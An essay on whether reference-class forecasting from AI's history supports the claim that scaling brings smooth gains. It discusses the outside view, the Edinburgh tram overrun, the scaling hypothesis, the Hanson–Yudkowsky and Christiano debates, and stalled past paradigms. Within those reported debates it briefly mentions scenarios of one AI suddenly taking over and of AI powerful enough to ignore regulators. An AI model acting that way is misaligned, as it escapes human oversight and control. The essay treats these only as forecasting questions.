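# Forecasting AI from its own history: do past paradigms show whether scaling brings smooth gains in capability?

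## Reference classes, scaling and the three claims to be tested

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how something will turn out from the record of similar past cases. A planner estimating the cost of a new railway looks up how far earlier railways overran their budgets and raises the new budget to match. The earlier railways are the reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to help predict its outcome. Two psychologists developed the method in the 1970s to correct over-optimistic plans, and since 2004 the British government has required a version of it for large transport projects.

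Researchers have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems in several general ways, or paradigms. In one, programmers wrote the rules by hand. In the present one, developers train large neural networks on text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers have made these networks far more capable by using more computing power and data with much the same method, and some expect that method to produce human-level general intelligence. Whether AI's history supports this expectation depends on which past cases one considers and on what exactly these developers predict.

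### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished two kinds of information a forecaster may have. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the author, style and plot of a new novel, while distributional information concerns how similar cases usually turn out, such as the sales of novels in general. People rely on singular information even when it is scarce and unreliable. For instance, scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take even though they remember missing earlier deadlines, an error Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy.

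Part of their explanation is that the chance of at least one mishap may be large even when each is unlikely. A building is finished on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. With ten independent mishaps, each with a probability of 10%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A planner who goes through the project step by step sees ten small risks and expects none of them to happen. The remedy is to ask how long such projects usually take instead of trying to foresee what will go wrong. Kahneman and Tversky called these approaches "external" and "internal". Today they are usually called the outside view, a forecast made from the record of similar cases, and the inside view, a forecast made from a model of how the particular case works.

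*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story about this from his own career. He was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of similar teams at the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. There was no reason to think this team was better than the others, and if anything it was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later. The expert had known all of this when writing down the first guess, but had not thought of it as relevant.

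### The steps of a forecast

Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, reduces the method to three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class: how many cases turned out well, badly or very badly.
3. Place the present case in that distribution.

The last step needs some care, because a forecaster usually does know something about the case at hand. Kahneman and Tversky gave a rule for combining the two views. Start from the average of the class and move toward the intuitive estimate, but only as far as past predictions of that kind have deserved:

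forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which in practice lies between 0 (the predictions are worthless) and 1 (they are perfect). Suppose a publisher guesses that a book will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type average 4,000. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. This method combines the outside view with the inside view, and gives the inside view more weight when the publisher has a better track record.

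Kahneman and Tversky admitted a drawback: forecasts made this way stay near the average of the class and will hardly ever predict something beyond all previous experience. They answered that a forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, and that in most situations this is a bad trade-off. With AI, the exceptional case is what people want to know about, so the trade-off looks less clear.

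### The Edinburgh tram

The first practical use of the method that Flyvbjerg records was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Line 2 of a planned tram network in Edinburgh. The promoters put the base cost at £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, to allow for contingencies and their own optimism, for a total of about £320 million.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had just compiled the record of cost overruns for Britain's Department for Transport. Their class for rail held 46 projects. Half of such projects could be expected to overrun by no more than 40%, and four in five by no more than 57%. Arup applied these figures to the base cost:

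- for even odds of staying within budget, £255 million × 1.40 = £357 million;
- for an 80% chance of staying within budget, £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

The promoters' total was therefore too low to give even a 50% chance of covering the cost. Arup did not need to identify any specific risk in Edinburgh to reach this conclusion.

The outcome is only a rough test of the 2004 figures, because the city never built Line 2 as then planned. In 2007 it approved a budget of £498 million for a line from the airport to Newhaven. A shortened version opened in 2014, three years late, for £776 million. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the overrun at 52% after inflation. (The public inquiry later arrived at a higher cost of £835.7 million, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*.) The planners of 2007 had built up their risk allowance item by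 item from a list of possible mishaps, and were 90% confident that 15% would be enough. Judging by past rail projects, they needed nearly 70% for the same confidence. The 52% overrun was far above the planners' allowance but fairly ordinary compared with the 46 other rail projects. If anything, it understates how far the tram went over budget, since the budget was for a longer line.

### Compute, data, loss and benchmarks

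Compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a computer does in a day at a million billion per second. Training data is the material the model learns from, which for GPT-3 was mostly text from the internet.

In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the network predicts each next piece of a text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct answer more probable. The result is called a base model. Its pretraining loss is its average error in predicting text it was not trained on. If the model gave the correct next character a probability p, its error on that character is −log₂ p bits. Giving equal probability to all 256 possible values of a byte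 results in an error of 8 bits.

Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the best-known statement of the idea, describes what a model learns as its loss falls. Learning which letters are common brings the loss to about 5 bits per character, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits. People who play the same guessing game reach roughly 0.7. Developers also report the loss as perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits. A loss of 3.32 bits means a perplexity of 10, so the model is as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely continuations.

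A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which developers score a model. Loss and benchmark scores often improve together, but they measure different things. Branwen compares a model that guesses at random whether a person called Janelle is "he" or "she" with one that always gets it right. Any reader would notice the difference at once, yet it changes the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. A barely visible drop in loss can therefore accompany an obvious change in what the model can do.

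### The scaling conjecture

Branwen, an independent writer, published the essay in May 2020, prompted by GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, but was otherwise very similar. Its loss continued the downward trend seen in smaller models, although Branwen had expected the gains from size to be tapering off by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 could also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which GPT-2 had not shown it could do and nobody had designed GPT-3 to do.

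Branwen based the strong scaling hypothesis on this. It holds that once researchers find a design they can enlarge at will, they need only train bigger networks on more data, and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Branwen contrasts it with a weak scaling hypothesis, which the essay attributes to DeepMind and under which general intelligence needs several distinct algorithms that researchers must invent one at a time and can then enlarge.

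The argument for the strong version is that a model first reduces its loss by learning easy things like spelling, and once it has learned these, it can improve only by learning harder ones. To predict the end of a story about ice cream in a freezer, it helps to know that the ice cream won't melt. To predict the conclusion of a proof or the next move in a quarrel, it helps to be able to reason and to understand what other people want. So a model that predicted text as well as people do would have had to acquire most of what we call understanding.

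Branwen had long found this argument hard to refute and hard to believe, and lists ways it could fail. There might not be enough text in the world, the network might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason, or the design might be wrong for abstract thought, so that models "saturate at poor performance" whatever their size. GPT-3 persuaded Branwen that none of these obstacles had yet appeared, though they still could. The argument is also an inside view, since it rests on a theory of how networks learn. It describes what a model would know if its loss fell far enough, but not whether the loss will fall that far or at what cost.

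In debates about the future of AI, the scaling conjecture is the claim that adding compute and data to one general recipe improves general intelligence smoothly. Branwen, a leading advocate of scaling, did not claim that the improvement would be smooth. Branwen thought the loss was predictable, but asked in the essay what abilities a further fall in loss would bring and answered, "I don't know." Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen reported that "the curves have not bent" but forecast more "patchiness and abruptness in capabilities". Branwen therefore expected loss to fall smoothly and abilities to improve unevenly.

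### Continuation, smoothness and sufficiency

People who say that scaling works may mean any of three things. Continuation is the claim that progress will go on at about its recent pace. Smoothness is the claim that more input brings steady improvement, without jumps far off the earlier trend. Sufficiency is the claim that scaling up present methods far enough will produce human-level general intelligence without a new paradigm.

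An invented example shows how some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Suppose there were a single scale of general ability on which human level is 100. AI is at 40 and has lately gained 10 points a year. Developers have multiplied their compute by the same factor every year and keep doing so. Here are four ways the next years could go.

| Path | Now | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Continuation | Smoothness | Sufficiency |
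|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off for good just above 62 | 40 | 54 | 60 | 62 | fails | holds | fails |
| Stands still, then leaps 30 points, twice | 40 | 40 | 70 | 100 | holds | fails | holds |
| Steady, but a new paradigm takes over at 70 because the old one can go no further | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | holds | holds | fails |
| Slows to 3 points a year and reaches 100 in year 20 | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 | fails | holds | holds |

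Progress on the first path is perfectly smooth but stops well short of human level. On the second path, progress comes in leaps and reaches human level at the same average pace as before. An observer who checked the second path in year 2, a year before its first leap, would conclude that scaling had failed. The third path is hard to interpret from a chart of AI progress, because the line stays straight while the recipe changes. Such a chart would be evidence for continuation but not for sufficiency.

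Evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for another. A loss curve that falls steadily over many increases in compute supports smoothness, but only the smoothness of loss. Sufficiency also requires that abilities keep improving as loss falls, and that loss can fall far enough before money, chips or text run out.

### Why AI is harder than railways

First, there are very few past cases. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30 past projects, and preferably more. The British figures for roads came from 172 projects. AI has had about ten paradigms at most, and even that count depends on where one paradigm ends and the next begins.

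They also differ widely. A cost overrun is a percentage, and it means much the same thing for a tram in Edinburgh as for a metro elsewhere. No such measure exists for comparing a program of hand-written rules with a neural network trained on much of the internet. They ran on different machines, took in different inputs and attempted different tasks, and the scale from 0 to 100 in the example above has no real equivalent. Flyvbjerg warns that the right class is harder to find for new technologies. His method works best for projects that are new to their planners but familiar elsewhere, such as a city's first tram.

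*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg et al., 2013) argues that forecasters learn when similar problems come up often and the results are quick and clear. Weather forecasters have these conditions every day. Road planners have them to some degree and rail planners less so, which may be one reason why rail overruns are on average about twice as large as road overruns. AI forecasters may wait decades to learn whether a paradigm worked. It is also unclear in which direction their forecasts should be corrected. Builders err toward optimism, so the Department for Transport knows to add to their estimates. Branwen complains that AI experts make the opposite error and kept announcing limits that the next model passed.

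The most serious difficulty concerns sufficiency. All 46 railways in the British class had a final cost, but no AI paradigm has yet reached human-level general intelligence, so the AI class contains no successes. This is weak evidence against the present paradigm because the run of failures is short. If there had been five earlier paradigms, each with a 30% chance of success, all five would still have failed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The first success at anything also comes after an unbroken record of failure. Kahneman and Tversky classed some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukemia, as essentially unique problems, for which the forecaster has little to go on except the details of the case. Forecasting human-level AI may well be such a problem.

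They did suggest a way round the problem for less extreme cases, which is to forecast a different quantity. For example, a forecaster can compare two very different products by the percentage each went over budget, even though their development costs are hard to compare. The same approach works for part of the scaling conjecture. A forecaster can ask how long steady trends in a technology's performance tend to last, or how often sudden jumps interrupt them, instead of asking when AI will reach human level. There are many past cases of this kind, in AI and outside it, and they provide evidence about continuation and smoothness but not about sufficiency. The forecaster must still choose among many possible reference classes, from chess programs to steamships, which may give different answers.

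## Why the choice of past cases decides the forecast

### The reference class problem

Every outside view relies on the same inference. If a share p of the cases in class F have property G, and the present case is in F, then the probability that it has G is p. But the present case is also in another class, F₂, where a different share, p₂, have G. The inference therefore gives two probabilities for the same event and no reason to prefer either.

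The logician John Venn illustrated the difficulty in 1876 with John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, and his chance of living to sixty-one. The estimate depends on whether one uses records of fifty-year-old Englishmen or of people with consumption. People who belong to both classes would be a closer match, but the share of them who reach sixty-one cannot be calculated from the shares in the two classes. Suppose 40 out of 50 long technology trends lasted another decade, but only 2 out of 10 AI paradigms did, and two cases belong to both classes. Neither, one or both of those two may have lasted, so the share in the overlap could be 0%, 50% or 100%. Matching on more details makes the class smaller. A class that matches today's AI models in every respect contains only those models, whose outcome the forecaster is trying to predict.

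The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability that offers real guidance, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief can announce "30%", but that gives nobody else a reason to act on it. Hájek's partial solution is to treat all probabilities as conditional. An event can have one probability given one reference class and a different probability given another, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. He conceded that this does not settle which probability a person should act on.

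Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* that statistical tools can keep the problem small across many predictions but cannot solve it for an individual one. The tools could therefore help a transport ministry that budgets for dozens of railways, but they would not solve the problem for someone forecasting the future of large language models.

### Five classes for the same models

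Today's large models belong to at least five classes used in this debate. The table gives the forecast that a plain reading of each class's record suggests. General-purpose technologies are those that many industries adopt, such as steam power and electricity.

| Class | Continuation | Smoothness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI paradigms | Fails: progress slows until a new paradigm arrives | Mixed: quick gains, then a stall | Fails: none has reached human level |
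| Software technologies, such as databases | Holds for years, then new versions add less | Holds: many small releases | Fails: programs keep to their original job |
| General-purpose technologies | Holds for decades | Holds: output grows steadily as industries adopt them | Doubtful: new designs replace the early ones |
| Evolution of brains | Fails: progress speeds up | Fails: slow growth, then a leap to humans | Holds: a larger brain of similar design was enough |
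| Trends in computing power | Holds for decades | Holds: steady doubling | No answer: faster chips are not a theory of intelligence |

Treating these rows as five separate and equally strong pieces of evidence would be a mistake. Computing is itself a general-purpose technology, so some of the same evidence appears in more than one row. The only row that favours sufficiency rests on a single event, the evolution of humans.

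How to read a past case is also open to dispute. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to use the evolution of brains to forecast how long AI will take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. The common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about 7 million years ago, and animals have been evolving for some 500 million years. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. Alexander calls the comparison forced, since there is no reason for the two histories to run at the same relative speed. Someone who says only that AI is "like evolution" makes a similar assumption without stating it.

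### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI ability that begins once AI is good enough to improve its own design. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether an outside view of such an event is possible. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, wrote that no past situation was similar enough, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the result should be.

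Hanson suggested a class anyway, which was predictions of events that the predictor described as unlike anything before. One could count how many of those events had happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must have had a good idea of the answer when he chose the class, and asked why he did not use predictions by people whose names end in N. Kahneman's curriculum team did not have this freedom to choose a class, because other curriculum teams were the obvious comparison. Hanson (2005) replied to Yudkowsky that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He pointed out that simple linear formulas often predict better than experts.

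By 2008 Hanson had a more specific class, the few occasions on which long-run growth changed pace. Yudkowsky lists Hanson's dates and doubling times in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), and the last column follows from them:

| What grew | Start | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 148 times |
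| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | 58 years at first, about 15 now | 57 times |

If the next speed-up fell within the same range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson himself estimated a week to a month. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he leaves fire, writing and computers out of this class because they did not change the basic growth rate. That test makes sense for a history of growth, but a forecast can include AI in the class only by assuming that it will change the growth rate, which is much of what the two men were arguing about.

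Yudkowsky's main objection, in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), was that precise calculation and the record of similar cases both fail when the underlying causes change. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand each part precisely. For a school project or a new curriculum, the record of similar projects works better than a plan. Once the causes change, he argued, the best one can do is reason about the new ones and draw rough conclusions. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He would not have bet against someone who extended it from 2008 to 2015. But human engineers produced that trend, so it is no guide to what would happen if much faster minds took over their work.

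Hanson replied by asking how well tested each side's concepts were. He relied on ideas from the study of economic growth, which many people had applied to many events, while Yudkowsky relied on ideas he had mostly worked out alone. In a comment on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson also denied that he was matching surface features and said he had tried to explain the pattern of growth by deeper causes. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

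Both had good arguments. A trend can break when its cause changes, and a causal story built on untested concepts can go badly wrong. In 2008, Hanson listed two feasible routes to AI as common ground: writing it by hand and copying human brains. He did not list large networks trained on text. That omission counts against detailed inside views, including Hanson's expectation that brain copies would come first.

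Yudkowsky called the exchange of rival reference classes "reference class tennis". Whatever happens with AI, the class that matches the result will look right afterwards. If AI transforms the economy gradually, people will say it resembled the invention of farming. If one AI suddenly takes over, they will say it resembled the origin of life. If nothing happens, they will compare the forecasts to failed religious prophecies.

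### Yudkowsky and Christiano on smooth progress

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued for gradual change. In a 2018 essay he predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled over a one-year period. It now doubles about every 25 years. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly weaker one that also changes the world a great deal. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this at length in an online chat.

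Yudkowsky objected that one can always look back and find some part of the process that was continuous. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started a self-sustaining reaction, it was already close to doing so. A reactor's output depends on its multiplication factor, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The factor changed smoothly but the output did not, because after 10,000 generations a factor of 0.999 leaves about one neutron in 22,000, while a factor of 1.001 multiplies the neutrons by about 22,000.

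Anything that only ever rises has some measure on which its progress is smooth. We can label each level with the date it was reached, and progress on that scale is a straight line by definition, however suddenly the world changed. The claim that AI progress is smooth therefore means nothing unless someone specifies the measure before seeing the data.

Yudkowsky's favourite case of a leap was human evolution. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery, but they have not come even partway to reaching the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could release a large unused potential. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it sets one up, but few companies would have missed such an easy gain. AI developers try to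 make their systems useful all along, so Christiano expected them to find the easy gains early. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, the human case still proves that a fairly small change to a brain can add a great many abilities at once.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Yudkowsky saw it as a break in the trend, while Christiano thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expected such jumps to be much rarer in an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars on research, so his claim applies to technologies with heavy investment, not to technology in general.

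Commenters on Alexander's essay pointed out that the GPT models had mostly stayed on the existing trend in predicting text. Branwen answered that the trend had not shown which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Yudkowsky called it a shell game to point to smooth loss curves and then promise smooth abilities. Christiano offered to forecast revenue, jobs or any benchmark on gradualist assumptions, and invited Yudkowsky to name a better measure if he disliked these. Yudkowsky did not expect revenue to give much warning, because regulation could keep useful AI off the market until AI was powerful enough to ignore regulators.

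Christiano's offer is the better scientific practice because it could prove him wrong. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to anyone who uses a loss curve as evidence about anything other than loss. They took another three months to find a question they disagreed on enough to bet, because they had similar expectations for the next few years.

An earlier post, *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, frames the disagreement as whether early general AI will improve mainly because existing systems move up their own curves or because new kinds of systems arrive on steeper ones. Records from the present paradigm provide evidence about the first possibility but little about the second.

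### Kokotajlo's case against the term "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, noticed that people were using "outside view" for almost anything. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists the uses he had heard, which include reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting for a suspected bias and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive was on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class.

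Kokotajlo objected that people trust these other methods because of evidence that doesn't apply to them. The evidence that outside views work comes from cases such as predicting project delays, where forecasters had records of many similar projects. It does not show that a hunch becomes more reliable when someone calls it an outside view. Kokotajlo reserved "reference class" for large sets of close matches and called a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy. By that standard, Hanson's four growth modes and Yudkowsky's chimpanzees are both analogies.

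A forecaster can accept all this and keep the term. Planners do neglect the record of similar projects, as the Edinburgh tram showed, and a name for the remedy is useful. Kokotajlo did not object to any of the methods on his lists. He wanted people to say which one they were using, and a forecaster who does that loses little by keeping the term.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Extrapolation is difficult for tasks on which AI has always scored zero, because there is no trend to extend. Ege Erdil, writing for the research group Epoch AI, argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do a little, but works poorly for tasks it cannot do at all. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics. Economists who described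 AI in the 2010s as a cheap way to make predictions did not foresee systems that write and draw.

Erdil makes the same criticism of the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of work that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of it would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all work. Saving about 15% of the cost of that work gives the 0.7% gain. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better version of existing AI, but it leaves out any work that AI learns to do during those ten years.

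The forecasters Erdil criticises extended a list of tasks, so their failures do not show that extrapolation fails in general. Someone who had instead extended the rate at which new abilities appeared would have expected surprises. Erdil extrapolates this way himself when he says that the next decade should bring changes as large as the last. He also chose his examples after they had failed, without counting the extrapolations that succeeded.

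For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would start from the human brain, which proves that such tasks are possible with limited resources. AI lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take more compute than developers have already used, which is 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, but no more than 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten in between, and expects the total used to grow a thousandfold, or three powers of ten, by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, the chance of finding the algorithm by then is 3/15, or 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, but adds that the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

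The 20% depends heavily on Erdil's choice to spread the probability evenly over powers of ten. Had he spread it evenly over the number of operations, the result would have been about one in a trillion. Powers of ten are the more sensible scale when nobody knows even the rough size of a number, but he chose them by judgment rather than from data. This is another form of the reference class problem, in which the forecaster has to choose a scale instead of a class. The brain is also a single case, and although it shows that human-level intelligence is possible, it doesn't show whether current methods are sufficient to reach it.

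### When AI does the research

Human researchers and engineers produced the progress recorded in every class in the earlier table except the evolution of brains. If AI takes over their work, the cause of those trends changes in the way Yudkowsky described. In his thought experiment, the engineers think a million times faster, so 18 months of thinking takes 47 seconds. Factories and experiments would not speed up by the same factor, but it would be strange if progress did not speed up at all.

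A simple formula shows how much the remaining steps matter. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If 80% of the work goes ten times faster, research as a whole speeds up 3.6 times. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the speed-up would be only 5 times. AI has to do nearly all of the work before research moves far faster than it has in the past, and Christiano expected AI to reach that point gradually. He imagined AI first doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that.

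Such a process could be smooth and still break the old trend. If AI ability doubled in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on, all the doublings together would fit into 24 months. In practice some resource would run out first, but a forecaster who had extended the old pace would have been wrong long before then.

Another argument is that AI systems doing research would only keep the old trends going. Alexander mentions research which found that steady scientific progress has usually required an exponentially growing number of scientists, presumably because the easy discoveries come first. Past trends already include that growth in effort, so when the supply of people runs short, AI may only make up the difference.

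AI research by AI therefore makes some classes of past cases inapplicable sooner than others. It weakens long forecasts based on the speed of human research the most, and forecasts for the next year or so the least. Hanson's class of growth transitions remains the most applicable because it already consists of changes of pace, though it has very few members. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains. Forecasters can track it to tell when the older records are going out of date.

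### Tests of a reference class

Some classes of past cases are clearly better than others, though nobody can prove that a class is the right one. The most important test is whether the causes that operated in the past cases also operate now. Large models have improved because developers spent more on compute and data and found better algorithms. Other technologies that improved through rising investment share some of these causes. Evolution did not depend on investment, and programs of hand-written rules grew through programmers' labour, so whatever stopped them may not stop neural networks. A forecaster should be able to name the cause of each past outcome and say whether it is present now.

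Even a well-chosen reference class provides limited evidence if it contains few cases. If all n past cases failed, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of success is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is 45% for five failed AI paradigms, and would be about 6% for 46 failures. Forecasters of human-level AI cannot use their own track record to make up for small classes because, as Sarma and colleagues note, the field lacks resolved forecasts by which to judge them.

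The forecast also depends on how much outcomes vary within a class. The overruns of the British rail projects were similar enough for planners to set a budget. Hanson's series has only three speed-ups, and they differ by a factor of almost five. If the cases in a class range from early failure to a century of growth, the forecast should be that whole range, because an average would hide it.

Finally, forecasters should choose the class, the measure and the rule for including cases before they look up the results. If someone tries five classes, each with an independent one-in-five chance of supporting a favourite conclusion by luck, the chance that at least one supports it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Choosing before seeing the results is hard with AI's own history, because anyone who knows the field already knows which paradigms stalled. It helps to use a list of cases that someone else compiled for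 a different purpose. If there isn't one, forecasters can publish the result for every class they tried.

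## What happened when earlier AI paradigms were scaled up

Of the past cases, earlier AI paradigms are the closest to today's models, and they give scaling the least support. But a paradigm that faded counts against scaling only if people scaled it, and some researchers gave up long before that. Each case is easier to judge if we know which input the builders meant to increase, what they promised, how far they went, what improved and why progress slowed. A paradigm has stalled when its builders keep increasing that input but get far less improvement than they expected.

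### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, built a machine that learned to recognise simple shapes. His Mark I Perceptron had 400 light sensors connected to 512 units, each of which switched on when enough of the sensors connected to it did. A weighted vote of these units decided the answer, and electric motors adjusted the weights after a mistake. Rosenblatt proved that this procedure finds a correct set of weights whenever one exists, so the obvious next step was to add more units and examples. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the machine to lead to computers that could walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence.

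Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) what such machines could not learn. The simplest case is a vote on two inputs that should come out "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Call the weights w₁ and w₂, and let the answer be "yes" when the total exceeds a threshold t. Then:

- with both inputs off the answer must be "no", so 0 ≤ t;
- with either input on alone it must be "yes", so w₁ > t and w₂ > t;
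- with both on it must be "no", so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second line implies that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2t, which is at least t because t is not negative. That contradicts the third line, so there are no working weights for training to find. Rosenblatt's middle units can solve this small example, but Minsky and Papert proved a more general result. A perceptron cannot tell whether the number of lit points in a picture is odd unless at least one unit is connected to every point. Adding units that are each connected to a small part of the picture doesn't help, however many there are.

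A second layer of adjustable weights would have solved the problem, but nobody then had a good way to train one, and Minsky and Papert guessed that deeper machines would be just as limited. This case is weak evidence about scaling because researchers turned away when the machines had only a few hundred units. They were persuaded by a correct proof about one design and by Minsky and Papert's guess, which turned out to be wrong.

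### Search and the Lighthill report

Other researchers treated thinking as search. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon began in 1957 with the programmer Cliff Shaw, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. Scaling this approach meant using faster computers, which could try more steps. According to an online history, *The Lighthill Report 1973*, Simon predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem.

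The programs solved puzzles and simple proofs but did badly on realistic problems because the possibilities multiply at every step, which researchers call the combinatorial explosion. If each step offers 10 choices, there are 100,000 ways to take five steps and 10²⁰ ways to take twenty. A computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further ahead in the same time.

In 1972 the applied mathematician James Lighthill, an outsider to AI, spent two months reviewing the field for the Science Research Council, a major funder of British research. His survey appeared the next year, with other scientists' replies, in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mainly of building robots. He found respectable progress in the first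 two, though less than researchers had hoped, and even more disappointment in the third. In automation, for example, programs read printed characters well but recognised speech and translated languages very poorly. He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

Combinatorial explosion means that searching further ahead necessarily takes far more computation, but it doesn't make progress impossible. In games like chess, looking a few moves further ahead improves play a lot, so programs kept improving for decades as computers got faster. In open-ended problems, a few more steps helped little, so the same method stalled despite the same growth in computing power.

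### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

One answer to the explosion was to give programs knowledge, so that they had less to search. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, describe how this worked in Dendral, a Stanford program that inferred the structure of molecules. For one compound, the limits of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 possible structures. Each added source of chemical knowledge reduced the number:

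| Knowledge added | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Rules about which atoms can bond | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Adding knowledge always helped, but the gains were very uneven. The third addition removed about a sixth of the remaining candidates, and the fourth removed all but one.

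Dendral led to expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules made a program competent at a typical narrow task, and that doubling that number took it most of the way to expert level. Companies built thousands of these systems. One configured computers for the manufacturer DEC. It saved DEC about $40 million a year and grew from under 1,000 rules to more than 10,000.

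Beyond a certain point, new rules in an expert system mostly covered rare cases, and people had to supply them one at a time. The programs also failed badly outside their subject. For example, a program for skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. Engineers could not cover more subjects by joining many systems together, because the builders of each had simplified the world in a different way.

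Japan's trade ministry tried scaling inference speed instead. Its Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982, aimed to build computers that could perform up to a billion logical inferences per second, when a good workstation performed about 100,000. Engineers built fast parallel machines with hundreds of processors, and by 1992 the project had spent over ¥50 billion, or about $400 million. But faster inference did not remove the need for people to write the rules, and ordinary computers soon caught up with the special hardware.

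### Cyc

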